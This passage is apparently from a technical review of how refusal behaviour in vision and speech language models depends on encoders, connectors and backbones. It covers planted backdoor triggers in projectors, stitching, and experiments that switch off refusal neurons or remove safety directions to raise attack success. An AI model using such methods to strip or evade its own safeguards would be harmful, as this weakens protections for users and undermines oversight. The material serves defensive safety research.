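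The size of the shift had a correlation above 0.95 with the length of the encoder's vector for each patch. *ProjLens* therefore proposes that the trigger changes the length of some patch vectors, which changes how far their soft tokens move towards the planted behaviour. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak support, because any linear change to a projector moves a soft token twice as far when the input vector is twice as long, with or without a backdoor. A better test would lengthen the vectors of a clean image and check whether the model then refuses. The study also had no comparison projector trained only on clean examples, so some of the shared shift may come from ordinary learning.

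The shift also affects images without the trigger, for which the average per-token probability of the planted refusal rose from 13.3% to 50.9%. At 50.9% per token, a twenty-token sentence has a total probability of roughly one in a million, so the increase doesn't mean that the model was close to refusing half of these images. With the trigger, the average was 97.1%, which gives a sentence of the same length a total probability of about 55%.

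### Dependence on the encoder and backbone

In both findings, the behaviour depends on the networks used in training. In the first layer, each v is a direction in the vectors of LLaVA's CLIP encoder. If a new encoder represents the same content along other directions, the old v will measure something else. If the new encoder's vectors are generally longer, the projector may move every image's soft tokens far enough to cause a refusal, and if they are shorter, it may never move them far enough.

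In the second layer, each u is a direction in the backbone's input space. A shift towards "I" and "m" in Vicuna's embeddings has no fixed meaning in another language model, because those tokens have different embeddings there. The shift may or may not also match a direction that the backbone itself uses for refusal.

*ProjLens* does not test a new encoder or backbone. Its detailed analysis covers planted triggers, so we can only infer that refusals from ordinary safety training take the same low-rank form. It is safer to infer that these refusals depend on both the encoder and the backbone, because that dependence holds for any projector.

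### Triggers that failed

Two attempts to plant a refusal failed. The success rate was 1.50% when the trigger was a smaller coloured patch and 7.65% when it was weak noise in a small area. *ProjLens* attributes the first failure to the trigger affecting too few patch vectors, and the second to the noise changing the image too little.

The researchers had also trained a classifier to detect each trigger from the projector's output. Its F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms, was between 71 and 98 out of 100 for the four working triggers, but 19 for the small patch and 56 for the local noise. This fits the idea that a connector can respond only to information that its encoder passes on.

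But these failures don't show that the encoder missed the triggers. The classifier used the projector's output, so a low score could also mean that the projector hadn't learned to pass the information on. The classifier also averaged all 576 soft tokens, which would hide a change to only a few of them. In *BackdoorVLM*, with a frozen encoder, a patch of noise never triggered LLaVA's planted refusal when about 1% of the training examples were altered, but it worked 99.3% of the time at 5%. The encoder must have exposed the patch in both cases, and the model needed more altered examples to learn the trigger.

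A developer who replaces an encoder and finds that the model no longer refuses certain images would face the same uncertainty. Training a classifier directly on the new encoder's vectors would help resolve it. If the classifier can separate the harmful images from harmless ones, refitting the connector with suitable examples may restore the refusals. If even a good classifier can't, the vectors probably lack the information the connector needs.

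## Where a multimodal model decides to refuse

A projector can learn to make a frozen backbone refuse, but the backbone still produces the refusal. Whether a defended connector keeps working after a swap therefore depends partly on how the backbone turns its input into a refusal. Several research groups have found that refusal depends heavily on a limited set of the backbone's layers and neurons, and that harmful images often fail to activate them.

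### How researchers locate refusal

A backbone is a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each layer updates a vector for every token, including the soft tokens, and the last token's final vector determines the first word of the answer.

The simplest method is to compare these vectors. Li and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, using 100 pairs of harmless text requests and 100 pairs that each contained one harmless request and one harmful one. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two last-token vectors in each pair. The averages for the two kinds of pair began to separate around layer 9 and were furthest apart near layer 20. When the harm was in an image instead, they found no significant separation in these layers.

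A comparison like this can't establish that the model uses the difference when it decides to refuse, since the vectors may differ only because the topics do. To test that, researchers intervene: they change something inside the model, run it again and count the refusals. For example, they can remove a direction v of length one from an internal vector h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Researchers can also set a neuron's output to zero, or to its average on harmless requests. Damage to any part of a model might reduce refusals, so a good experiment makes the same change to random directions or neurons for comparison. In *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) tried one kind of intervention at the encoder, projector, fusion layers and backbone. Only the backbone intervention changed refusal, though other kinds of intervention might work at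 the other sites.

### The same content as text and as an image

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of why models fail to refuse harmful images. The researchers collected 20,531 images in seven categories, including guns, blood, pornography and alcohol, and used a model to caption each image. They asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the image or its caption, and counted how often each one avoided a harmful reply.

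This defence success rate averaged 33% on captions and 0.9% on images for LLaVA-1.6 with a Mistral backbone, and 75% and 4.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat. The backbones alone scored 34% and 76% on the captions, so adding vision barely affected their text safety.

To find the layers that start a refusal, Xu and colleagues used the matrix that normally converts the final layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. They applied it to every layer j and measured how much each token x gained over the previous layer:

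D_j(x) = log(P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x))

They took refusal to start at the first layer where a token such as "sorry" gained more than any other token in the vocabulary. They had prompted the model to apologise if the input was toxic, so the method may partly reflect that instruction. In each model, these layers formed a limited band, where the last token's attention to the harmful words also peaked.

A test of the band hid the harmful words from the model's attention in five layers at a time. Defence success fell most when those layers were in the band.

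In the same layers, the image vectors were much less similar to the caption vectors than a CLIP model's scores for the same pairs would suggest. Xu and colleagues then added the caption's average vector to every image token's vector, again in five layers at a time. This raised defence success on images, most of all within the band. The backbone can evidently refuse if these layers receive something close enough to harmful text. But the added vector came from the harmful caption, so the intervention also gave the model the harmful content as text. The result therefore doesn't prove that poor alignment was the only problem with the image vectors.

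### Training images to resemble their captions

Xu and colleagues based a training method on this finding, called text-guided alignment, or TGA. For each training image, they generate a caption and retrieve a related text from a large collection. They give the model the retrieved text with the image and add this term to the usual language-model loss:

Σ_j [ −cos(I_j, C_j) + log(1 + exp(cos(R_j, C_j) − cos(I_j, C_j))) ]

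I_j, C_j and R_j are the average vectors of the image, caption and retrieved text at layer j. The first part rewards similarity between the image and its caption. The second adds a larger penalty when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, which discourages the model from copying the retrieved text. The sum covers every layer of the backbone.

The training images are LLaVA's ordinary ones, and none of the training teaches the model to refuse a harmful image. Yet average defence success on harmful images rose to 21%, compared with less than 1% for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. The 21% is about 63% of the Mistral backbone's score on the equivalent captions. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions, was 71.7%, compared with 67.9% for a LLaVA-1.5 model with the same backbone.

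The refusals must therefore come mainly from what the backbone had already learned from text. The retrieval collection complicates this because it includes 5,000 harmful texts, so a harmful test image may arrive with harmful text beside it. But even without retrieved text, TGA beat LLaVA-1.5, and giving LLaVA-1.5 the retrieved text didn't significantly improve its safety. ECSO, a defence that converts images into text, averaged 19% on the same images, which also suggests that the main obstacle is getting the content to the backbone in a form it can refuse.

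A safer language model isn't enough by itself. Xu and colleagues took one with additional safety training on text and added vision using LLaVA's ordinary data. The resulting model refused only 8% of the harmful images on average.

TGA has two limits as evidence about connectors. The first training stage updates only the projector, but the second updates all the model's parameters, so the projector's share of the improvement is unknown. The paper also reports no false rejection rate for harmless images. In one of its examples of success, the model refuses to describe a man drinking beer, because alcohol is one of the harmful categories.

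### How an image shifts the internal vectors

An image can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful text. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using 1,110 harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless image that the model didn't need in order to answer. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

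| Input | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% |
| Request and a caption of the image | 5.5% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% |
| Request and the image with added noise | 57.2% |
| Request and the original image | 61.5% |
| Request and the original image, with internal correction | 3.2% |

A blank image caused nearly all the loss of safety, so the picture's content hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues plotted the last token's vectors from the top layer, inputs with an image were clearly separated from inputs without one. They propose that the backbone learned to refuse in the region that text inputs occupy, and that adding an image moves the vectors out of that region.

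Their correction, CMRM, estimates this shift and reverses it while the model runs:

h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h is the last token's vector for the real input, h_text is its vector for the request alone, and h_blank is its vector for the same request with a meaningless image. Using a single direction estimated from a whole dataset gave 5.4% unsafe replies, almost as good as a separate correction for each request. The separate corrections lowered accuracy on ScienceQA from 68.0% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the corrected model refuses harmless requests.

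Of the ranges compared, correcting all 32 layers worked best, leaving 4.3% of replies unsafe, compared with 16.9% when only layers 5 to 24 were corrected. The shift therefore seems to matter well beyond a narrow band of refusal layers.

Ordinary connector training may influence the size of the gap between image and text vectors. Yang and colleagues measured this gap right after the stage that trains only the projector. Across their models, it had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate of unsafe replies after the rest of the training.

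Adding an image can also make a model more likely to refuse. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in 22 settings, running some models with reasoning both on and off. A blank image clearly changed the overall tendency to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, raising it in ten and lowering it in seven. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different training data moved in opposite directions. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3% in one version and rose from 87.2% to 95.4% in the other, whose training included safety data.

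Zhang and colleagues also intervened in one of the models. Adding the internal shift that an image causes to text-only requests produced 21 more refusals per 100 requests, and removing the shift from requests with an image produced 17 fewer. A random direction of the same size had neither effect. In a model like this, CMRM would presumably make the model less safe.

They reject the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depends mainly on the text rather than the image. The disagreement is fairly small, because in their own experiments photographs had much the same effect as blank images. Both papers therefore suggest that an image's content has little effect on whether the model refuses a harmful text request, although the presence of an image can have a large effect.

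### Trained inputs that activate the refusal layers

Li and colleagues greatly increased refusals without changing any weights by inserting extra vectors between the image and the text. Unlike TGA, this method includes safety training on images. The 1,000 training examples were 400 harmful images paired with refusals, 400 harmless images with similarly worded questions, and 200 other harmless examples.

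Li and colleagues compared Llama's internal activations with and without the inserted vectors. Inserting them changed how the model processed harmful images much more than harmless ones, and this difference grew across roughly layers 9 to 20, where harmful and harmless text had also separated. The training images showed only blood, pornography, guns and insulting gestures, yet refusals also rose for other kinds of harm, from 35% to 93% for privacy and from 29% to 79% for political content. This would be hard to explain if the vectors encoded only the training categories.

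The evidence about layers comes only from comparison, since Li and colleagues didn't disable layers 9 to 20 to check whether the new refusals disappeared. With the inserted vectors, refusal also depended partly on the question's wording. Llama rarely refused ordinary harmless queries, but it refused 38% of harmless queries worded like the harmful training examples.

### Neurons shared by text, images and sound

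A backbone might use the same neurons to refuse harmful text, images and sound. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in three models that accept all three types of input. They multiplied each neuron's average activation by the length of its output weight vector to measure how much the neuron contributes to its layer's output. For each type of input, they took the 3% of neurons in each layer that scored highest on harmful requests and removed any that were also in the top 3% on harmless ones. The shared set consisted of the neurons that remained for all three types of input, and most of these were in the middle and later layers.

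In the model VITA, switching off the neurons found with text raised the attack success rate on text from 10.0% to 58.4%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Switching off only the shared neurons raised the average attack success rate across input types from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA and from 29.1% to 45.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni. General ability hardly changed.

Yu and colleagues then tripled the shared neurons' activations. Against attacks that combined text, images and sound, the success rate fell from 40.0% to 12.6% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 32.6% to 5.4% on VITA. On a benchmark of harmful videos, it fell from 30.6% to 13.9% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 33.7% to 22.7% on VITA, although they had used no video to find or strengthen the neurons. Video is a milder test than a new kind of input would be, since a video is a sequence of images, but the result suggests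 that several kinds of input share part of the refusal mechanism.

The shared neurons may have more to do with producing a refusal than with recognising harm. To find them, Yu and colleagues added a written instruction to every harmful request, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They added no instruction to the harmless requests. Some of the overlap between text, images and sound could therefore come from the instruction, which was the same in all three.

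*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* used a stricter test and found far less overlap. The researchers replaced the output of each candidate neuron, one at a time, with its average on harmless requests, and kept the neurons for which this made a refusal less likely. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model for text, but no more than nine for images. Replacing the text neurons' outputs also reduced refusals of harmful images paired with a neutral question by an average of 20 percentage points. Replacing the image neurons' outputs had no consistent effect.

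The two studies can both be right, because Yu and colleagues switched off large groups of neurons, which can have a strong joint effect even if no single neuron passes an individual test. The other study also found signs that image safety is spread out. In Qwen2.5-VL, the effect of removing safety directions levelled off after about five for text but kept growing up to 50 for images.

### Other places that may contribute

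Even if a layer is active during refusal, or disabling it reduces refusals, other layers may still be able to produce refusals. Backup neurons can also take over when the main ones stop working. The studies differ in how thoroughly they test for this.

| Study | Intervention in the backbone | Search for backups |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None for locating the layers | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Hid harmful words or added caption vectors, five layers at a time | No |
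| Liu and colleagues | Corrected the last token's vector over different ranges of layers | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Switched neurons off, with random neurons for comparison | No |
| *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* | Replaced neurons' outputs with harmless averages | Three rounds |

In Qwen2.5-VL, the first round of the search found 76 text neurons. With those disabled, a second round found 22 more, and a third found seven. Even with all three groups disabled, much of the refusal often remained. For Gemma-4-31B, the refusal rate for harmful images paired with a neutral question fell only from 89% to 63%. The study didn't examine the encoder or the projector, so its results don't show whether they contribute to the remaining refusals.

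Studies of text models also point to different layers. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing a harm direction at the most effective layer cut refusals from about 94% to 60%, while the same change at an early or late layer cut them by only 5 to 8 points. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) traces refusal signals to late layers. The methods differ too much to tell whether the models store refusal in different places, but there is no good reason to assume a standard location.

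### What a new backbone would have to provide

A connector that works by activating the backbone's refusal won't work with a language model that doesn't refuse. Even among the three backbones that Xu and colleagues tested, average defence success on the same harmful captions ranged from 24% to 76%. If a connector made every image equivalent to its caption, the models built on these backbones would still differ by that much.

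A new backbone that refuses reliably could still fail to refuse when its image input comes from the old connector. TGA trains images to match caption vectors inside one language model. In another model, the old soft tokens may fail to activate the layers or neurons that start a refusal, or may shift the model in the wrong direction, as blank images do in some models. Further training of the same backbone could cause a similar mismatch. Mapping safety directions from one model to the other might reduce the mismatch.

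TGA would at least be fairly easy to repeat for the new backbone, because it needs captions rather than harmful images paired with refusals.

Refusal is more likely to survive when only the encoder is replaced, because the language model keeps its refusal mechanism and the refitted connector only has to map harmful images to inputs that trigger it. But ordinary caption training probably won't be enough, since it left LLaVA-1.5 with almost no defence against harmful images.

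## Joining halves of two trained networks

A developer who refits a connector after a swap trains a small map between two networks that never trained together. Researchers have done something similar with image classifiers since 2015, when Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching, which also applies to speech connectors. Most of this research aims to compare networks, not build new ones, but it also measures how well a small map can join two networks and shows what may go wrong.

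### The method and its penalty

Researchers take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze both. They cut each one at a layer, keep the early part of B and the late part of A, and put a small trainable layer s between them. For an input x, the stitched network computes

F(x) = A_late(s(B_early(x)))

They train only s and then test the whole network. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) define the stitching penalty as the error that the best possible s leaves, minus the error of A on its own:

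penalty = min over s of error(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early) − error(A)

The symbol ∘ means that each part processes the output of the part to its right. If A misclassifies 5% of the test images and the stitched network misclassifies 7%, the penalty is two percentage points. Researchers can't try every s, so they train one by gradient descent. A high penalty may therefore mean only that training failed to find a good s.

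The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues mostly used a linear map that treats every position in the image alike, much as a LLaVA projector processes each patch separately. As a control, they took the early part from a network with random weights. The penalty was then high, especially for late cuts, so the map wasn't performing the task by itself.

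LLaVA has the same form, with the encoder as the early part, the backbone as the late part and the projector as s. The backbone can't process images on its own, though, so it has no error rate to subtract. After a swap, it is natural to compare the new system with the old one.

### How well the halves fit

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other lowered accuracy by at most about three points, wherever they cut the networks. Networks trained on separate sets of pictures gave a similar result. On ImageNet, joining networks that had learned their features without labels to one trained with labels lowered accuracy by at most about five points. A network trained on 10,000 pictures improved when its early layers were replaced with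 layers trained on 25,000.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) reached much the same conclusion with three network designs. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier, the stitched network kept nearly all of the second network's accuracy at most cuts, and 80% at the worst cut, after the first layer. Losses were also surprisingly small when they joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of faces.

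Joining the halves with no map at all gave ResNet-20 an average cross-entropy of 4.69, where a higher score means more disagreement with the second network's predictions. That is worse than assigning all ten classes equal probability regardless of the picture, which would score about 2.30. This resembles replacing an encoder without changing the connector.

Most of these pairs shared a design and a task, but the encoders that developers swap can differ in both. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, tested four such encoders: CLIP, SigLIP2, and two versions of DINO, which learns from images alone. Their usual map had two layers, like LLaVA-1.5's projector. They joined the first two of DINOv2's 24 layers to the rest of SigLIP2 and trained the map on labelled satellite pictures. The joined network was 25.1% accurate, compared with 53.5%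 for a simple classifier on SigLIP2's own features.

The networks were more compatible than that result suggests. When Mai and colleagues trained the map to reproduce SigLIP2's final features before training it on the labels, accuracy rose to 51.7%. With a cut after layer 22, the same change raised accuracy from 68.6% to 71.8%. They think labels alone give weak feedback at early cuts because the signal has to pass back through many frozen layers. A connector's training signal also has to pass back through all of the language model's layers, although captions provide feedback on every word rather than once per picture, as class labels do.

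The early layers still limit how well the stitched network performs. When they came from CLIP, the weakest of the four models in this test, the stitched network performed worse than the stronger model that supplied the later layers. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP had discarded information that the later layers couldn't recover.

### Right answers from unfamiliar vectors

*Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that a low penalty means the two networks represent images in similar ways. The researchers trained 16 small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of layers in one network to every block in the other. They expected each block to fit its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. But late blocks of the first network also worked well with much earlier blocks of the second, even though the second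 network then repeated processing that the first had already done.

The paper offers two possible explanations. The late layers may keep more detail about the picture than researchers usually assume, or the map may produce vectors that are unlike anything the second network normally processes but still lead to the right label. The paper tried to test the second explanation by measuring how far the stitched vectors were from the expected ones. The distances mostly supported it, but were too small to settle the question.

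Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that two networks can be joined successfully even when they have little in common. They trained one network on plain coloured squares, with one colour for each of ten classes, and another on grey handwritten digits. They then joined the first to the second, training and testing the map between them only on coloured squares. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every cut they tried. They got equally good results when they replaced the first network's output with ten clusters of random numbers.

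The map only had to send each colour to some vector that the digit network assigned to the right class. Similarly, a connector refitted on captions could produce soft tokens that lead to good captions without triggering the backbone's refusals.

### Two ways to fit the map

One way to fit the map, task-loss matching, trains it on the final answers. The other, direct matching, trains it to reproduce the vectors that the second network would have had at the cut. With y for the correct answer, they minimise the averages of these two quantities over the training inputs:

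task loss: loss(A_late(s(B_early(x))), y)

direct: ‖s(B_early(x)) − A_early(x)‖

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested stitching methods with a basic check. Under any sensible measure of similarity, a layer should be most similar to itself, and its best match in a second network of the same design should be the corresponding layer. They measured similarity by the stitched network's accuracy and counted how often the right layer scored highest.

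| Network and comparison | Task-loss matching | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, same network | 63.8% | 100% |
| Vision transformer, same network | 24.2% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, different starting weights | 35.3% | 66.4% |
| Vision transformer, different starting weights | 10.0% | 11.9% |

The vision transformer has twelve candidate layers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Neither fit does much better than that between two different transformers. This matters because CLIP encoders like LLaVA's are also vision transformers.

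Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to distinguish a layer's ordinary vectors from unusual ones. With task-loss matching, the detectors could often completely separate the stitched vectors from the ordinary ones, although the stitched networks were mostly very accurate. This sometimes happened even when the map joined a layer to itself and initially left its vectors unchanged. These results are much stronger evidence for Hernandez and colleagues' second explanation than their own test.

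Direct matching avoids unfamiliar vectors when a good match exists, but it doesn't account for which differences matter to the later layers. Suppose each vector at the cut has two numbers. The first is always 10 or −10, the second is always 0.1 or −0.1, and the later layers use only the second. A map that gets the first number right and always gives zero for the second has a squared error of only 0.01, out of an average squared length of 100.01, but it loses all the information the later layers need.

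Real networks show milder versions of this problem. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, direct matching often worked fairly well but caused severe accuracy loss at several cuts where task-loss matching succeeded. Mai and colleagues found that very small errors at an early cut could become large by the final layer, and that matching the final features instead greatly reduced those errors.

Both fits can also hide that two networks rely on different evidence. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one network on CIFAR-10 pictures with added pixels whose colour indicated the class, then joined it to a network trained on the ordinary pictures. At late cuts, the stitched network's predictions agreed closely with the ordinary network's under every fit they tried.

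They then started from random noise and computed images, each of which the first network represented almost exactly as it did a particular real picture. When they fitted the map on these images, using the second network's responses as targets, agreement soon fell to chance as they cut the networks at deeper layers. The second network, unlike the first, distinguished the computed images from their originals. A similar test could show whether a new encoder ignores features of harmful images that the old system relied on.

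### A small map can remove robustness

*On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) reports the stitching experiment closest to a safety test. The experiment used ResNet-18 classifiers, some hardened against adversarial images, and measured accuracy on clean images and under a strong attack.

They first cut a hardened network in two and rejoined the halves with a map trained for accuracy on clean pictures. Both halves were frozen and already fitted each other, so a map that changed nothing would have kept the network as it was. Training instead produced a map that raised accuracy on clean pictures at almost every cut but significantly lowered accuracy under attack, most of all at early cuts. Joining two different hardened networks had much the same effect.

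When Balogh and Jelasity included adversarial images in the map's training, joining two hardened networks preserved both kinds of accuracy. Joining a hardened network to an ordinary one generally didn't produce a robust network, even with this training. The main exception was when the hardened network came first and the cut was late, which they attribute to the images already being clustered by class at that depth.

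This result is a serious warning for a connector trained against adversarial images, as in ProEAT's first stage, because a small map removed much of a network's robustness even though the network itself was unchanged. The experiment put the map inside classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a multimodal model. Adding adversarial images to the refit would be a sensible precaution.

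### Stitching without a trained map

Another approach avoids training a map for each new pair. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) describes relative representations, which replace a network's vector for an input with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

r(x) = (cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(aₙ)))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the anchors and cos is cosine similarity. Rotating all of an encoder's vectors, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the list unchanged.

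In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful and harmless images lay along different axes, and the new encoder swapped the two axes. If one harmful and one harmless image serve as anchors, a harmful image has the list (1, 0) with either encoder, because the swap moves the anchors' vectors along with its own. A connector trained on these lists would pass on the same soft tokens after the swap, without being refit.

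The later part must have been trained on relative representations, so this wouldn't work for an existing LLaVA projector. A developer would have to plan for it before training the defence. The encoders must also give closely matching similarities between images, including harmful and adversarial ones. If no anchor resembles a certain kind of harmful content, the list of similarities may not distinguish it from something harmless. Moschella reports successful transfers between networks for images, text, audio and graphs, in tasks such as classification, retrieval and generation, but these don't test refusals.

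### What a low penalty can hide

Some recent work uses stitching to build models for practical use. In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) choose where to join two networks by attaching a simple classifier to each block and comparing the class probabilities. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, their stitched networks were up to 1.21 points more accurate on ImageNet than those from an earlier method that used the same amount of computation. They also joined Llama models with one and three billion parameters. After further training, they tested the result on questions that invite common misconceptions, scoring its answers by how many words and phrases they shared with reference answers. Of these experiments, this test comes closest to measuring how a chat model behaves, but it doesn't measure refusal.

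The stitching experiments here measured accuracy or similar scores, and none measured refusal. A low penalty on ordinary data says nothing about rare harmful inputs. Suppose that 1% of the test inputs are harmful and that the original model handles 95% of all inputs correctly, harmful and harmless alike. If the stitched model fails on every harmful input and does as well as before on the rest, its accuracy is

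0.99 × 95% = 94.05%

Accuracy falls by less than one point, and could never fall by more than one point, whatever its original level, because only 1% of the inputs are affected. Bansal and colleagues treated penalties three times that size as close matches. A slight improvement on harmless inputs would hide the failure entirely. If accuracy on those inputs rose to 96%, total accuracy would be 95.04%, a little higher than before.

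Harmful inputs therefore need their own score. Joining a network to itself would also be a useful control here. A developer could keep the same encoder and language model, refit the connector on the data planned for the swap, and count refusals before and after. If refusals fell, the cause would be the refit rather than a new encoder or language model.

Direct matching may also be a better way to refit the connector when only the encoder changes. A developer who still has the old encoder can run the old system on any image, including harmful and adversarial ones, and train the new connector to reproduce the resulting soft tokens. Mai and colleagues' results suggest matching the backbone's later vectors as well, perhaps in the layers where refusal begins. With a new language model, the old soft tokens are the wrong targets, although similar maps can transfer safety directions from one model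 to another.

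## Moving a speech connector to another language model

After a change of language model, a developer can keep the old connector and add a linear map, called a bridge, that translates its soft tokens for the new model. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) tested many such bridges on speech recognition, with every encoder and language model frozen. They didn't measure safety, but a developer reusing a safety-trained connector would also have to move it to a language model it never trained with.

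### The connector, the bridge and the score

The experiments used two speech encoders, Whisper-Small and Moonshine-Base, and three backbones, Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, with between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The encoders produce 40 to 50 vectors per second of sound. For each vector h, the connector supplies one soft token to backbone A:

z_A = N(W_A N(h) + b_A)

Here N normalises a vector by subtracting the average of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each number. Each N in the formula has its own learned scales and offsets. Kielian and colleagues trained these connectors on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of English audiobook recordings with transcripts.

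To move a connector to backbone B, they passed its soft tokens through a bridge of the same form:

z_B = N(W_AB N(z_A) + b_AB)

Backbone B received these vectors with an instruction to transcribe the audio. The bridges computed directly, without gradient descent, had no inner normalisation or offset.

They scored the transcripts by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

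If the correct transcript is "open the door" and the model writes "open a red door", it has one wrong word and one extra word. Two errors against a three-word transcript give a word error rate of 67%. An empty output scores 100%, and a long irrelevant one can score far more.

The Whisper connector had an error rate of 3.24% on Gemma-2, the language model it was trained with. A connector trained directly for Gemma-3 reached 2.98%, so even this simple design worked well. These rates, like the others below, are for the easier of LibriSpeech's two test sets.

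### Bridges fitted on words

The easiest bridge to build needs no recordings. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 have 163,983 tokens in common, so one can use least squares to fit a matrix that maps one model's embeddings of these tokens to the other's. If the two input spaces were related by a linear map, as in the exact corrections at the start, this matrix would also map the soft tokens correctly.

The method works for words. Kielian and colleagues replaced Gemma-3's embeddings of nearly all the shared tokens with translated Gemma-2 embeddings. Accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, fell only from 78.56% to 77.15%. The fit was loose, with an average cosine similarity of 0.58 between translated and true embeddings on held-out tokens. So the poor fit that Lee and colleagues found between Kimi's and Qwen3's embeddings doesn't rule out a usable translation of words.

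The same matrix was useless for speech, and so were bridges trained by gradient descent on text. In that training, the bridge passed the old model's embeddings of a text to the new backbone, which had to copy out the text. The backbone learned to copy almost perfectly but couldn't transcribe speech. The table gives word error rates for bridges from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3.

| Bridge fitted on | Whisper connector | Moonshine connector |
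|---|---|---|
| No bridge, original backbone | 3.24% | 4.49% |
| Shared vocabulary | 263.67% | 331.45% |
| Transcripts, as text | 374.90% | 394.50% |
| Wikipedia text | 475.17% | 490.78% |
| Whisper connector's soft tokens | 3.22% | 75.35% |
| Moonshine connector's soft tokens | 67.35% | 4.29% |
| Both connectors' soft tokens | 3.09% | 4.27% |

Across all pairs of backbones, the researchers tried 113 combinations of a connector and a bridge fitted without audio. Each combination transcribed the same 5,559 test recordings, and none of the 628,167 transcriptions had an error rate below 50%.

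Adding random noise to the text embeddings during training didn't help the text-trained bridge, with error rates between 100% and 144%. The noise was meant to test whether the bridge only needed to tolerate noisier inputs.

With any of these connectors, the attack success rate would almost certainly be close to zero, but only because the language model can't recover the request from the connector's output.

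### Bridges fitted on the connector's own output

Kielian and colleagues got a very different result when they trained the bridge on recordings, using the soft tokens that the connector actually produces. All nine of these bridges worked, with error rates from 3.22% to 9.04%. The Whisper connector had essentially the same error rate on Gemma-3 (3.22%) as on Gemma-2 (3.24%). The worst case was the Moonshine connector, whose error rate doubled from 4.49% on Gemma-2 to 9.04% after the move to the smaller Qwen2.5.

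But this is a refit, because every training step needs a recording with its transcript and a backward pass through the new backbone, just as training a new connector does. The bridge from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 also has about 5.9 million weights, three times as many as a new Whisper connector for Gemma-3. The bridge had a higher error rate than the new connector wherever the two could be compared, but the bridge had trained for only one pass over the data, while the new connector had trained for five.

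Nor does a working bridge show that the two language models have related input spaces. Leave out the normalisations and offsets, and let W_B be the matrix of a connector trained directly for the new backbone. If the old connector's matrix W_A preserves all the information in the encoder's vectors, some matrix L undoes it, so that L W_A is the identity. The bridge M = W_B L then gives

M W_A h = W_B L W_A h = W_B h

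for every encoder vector h. In other words, a bridge that reproduces the new connector exists even if the two language models have nothing in common. The normalisations make the real case less exact, but Kielian and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the way they trained the bridges.

### The same bridge with another connector

A bridge that translates one model's input space into another's should work for any connector trained for the first model. The researchers tested this by keeping the bridge and replacing the encoder and its connector. Both connectors had been trained for the first model, so only the bridge was new to the replacement.

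The experiments covered 16 combinations: four pairs of backbones, two encoders, and bridges fitted either on soft tokens alone or on an equal mixture of soft tokens and text. In 14 of them, the median recording had an error rate above 98%. In the other two, the partial successes in the table, the median recording had an error rate of 21% or 24%. Long runaway outputs, and in one case 361 empty ones, raised the overall error rates to 67% and 75%.

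Adding text to the training data made these two cases worse. The Whisper connector's error rate through the Moonshine bridge rose from 67% to 452%, and the Moonshine connector's error rate through the Whisper bridge rose from 75% to 154%. Yet the bridges trained on the mixed data handled both text and their own connector's soft tokens well, so a bridge can work on two very different kinds of input and still fail on a third.

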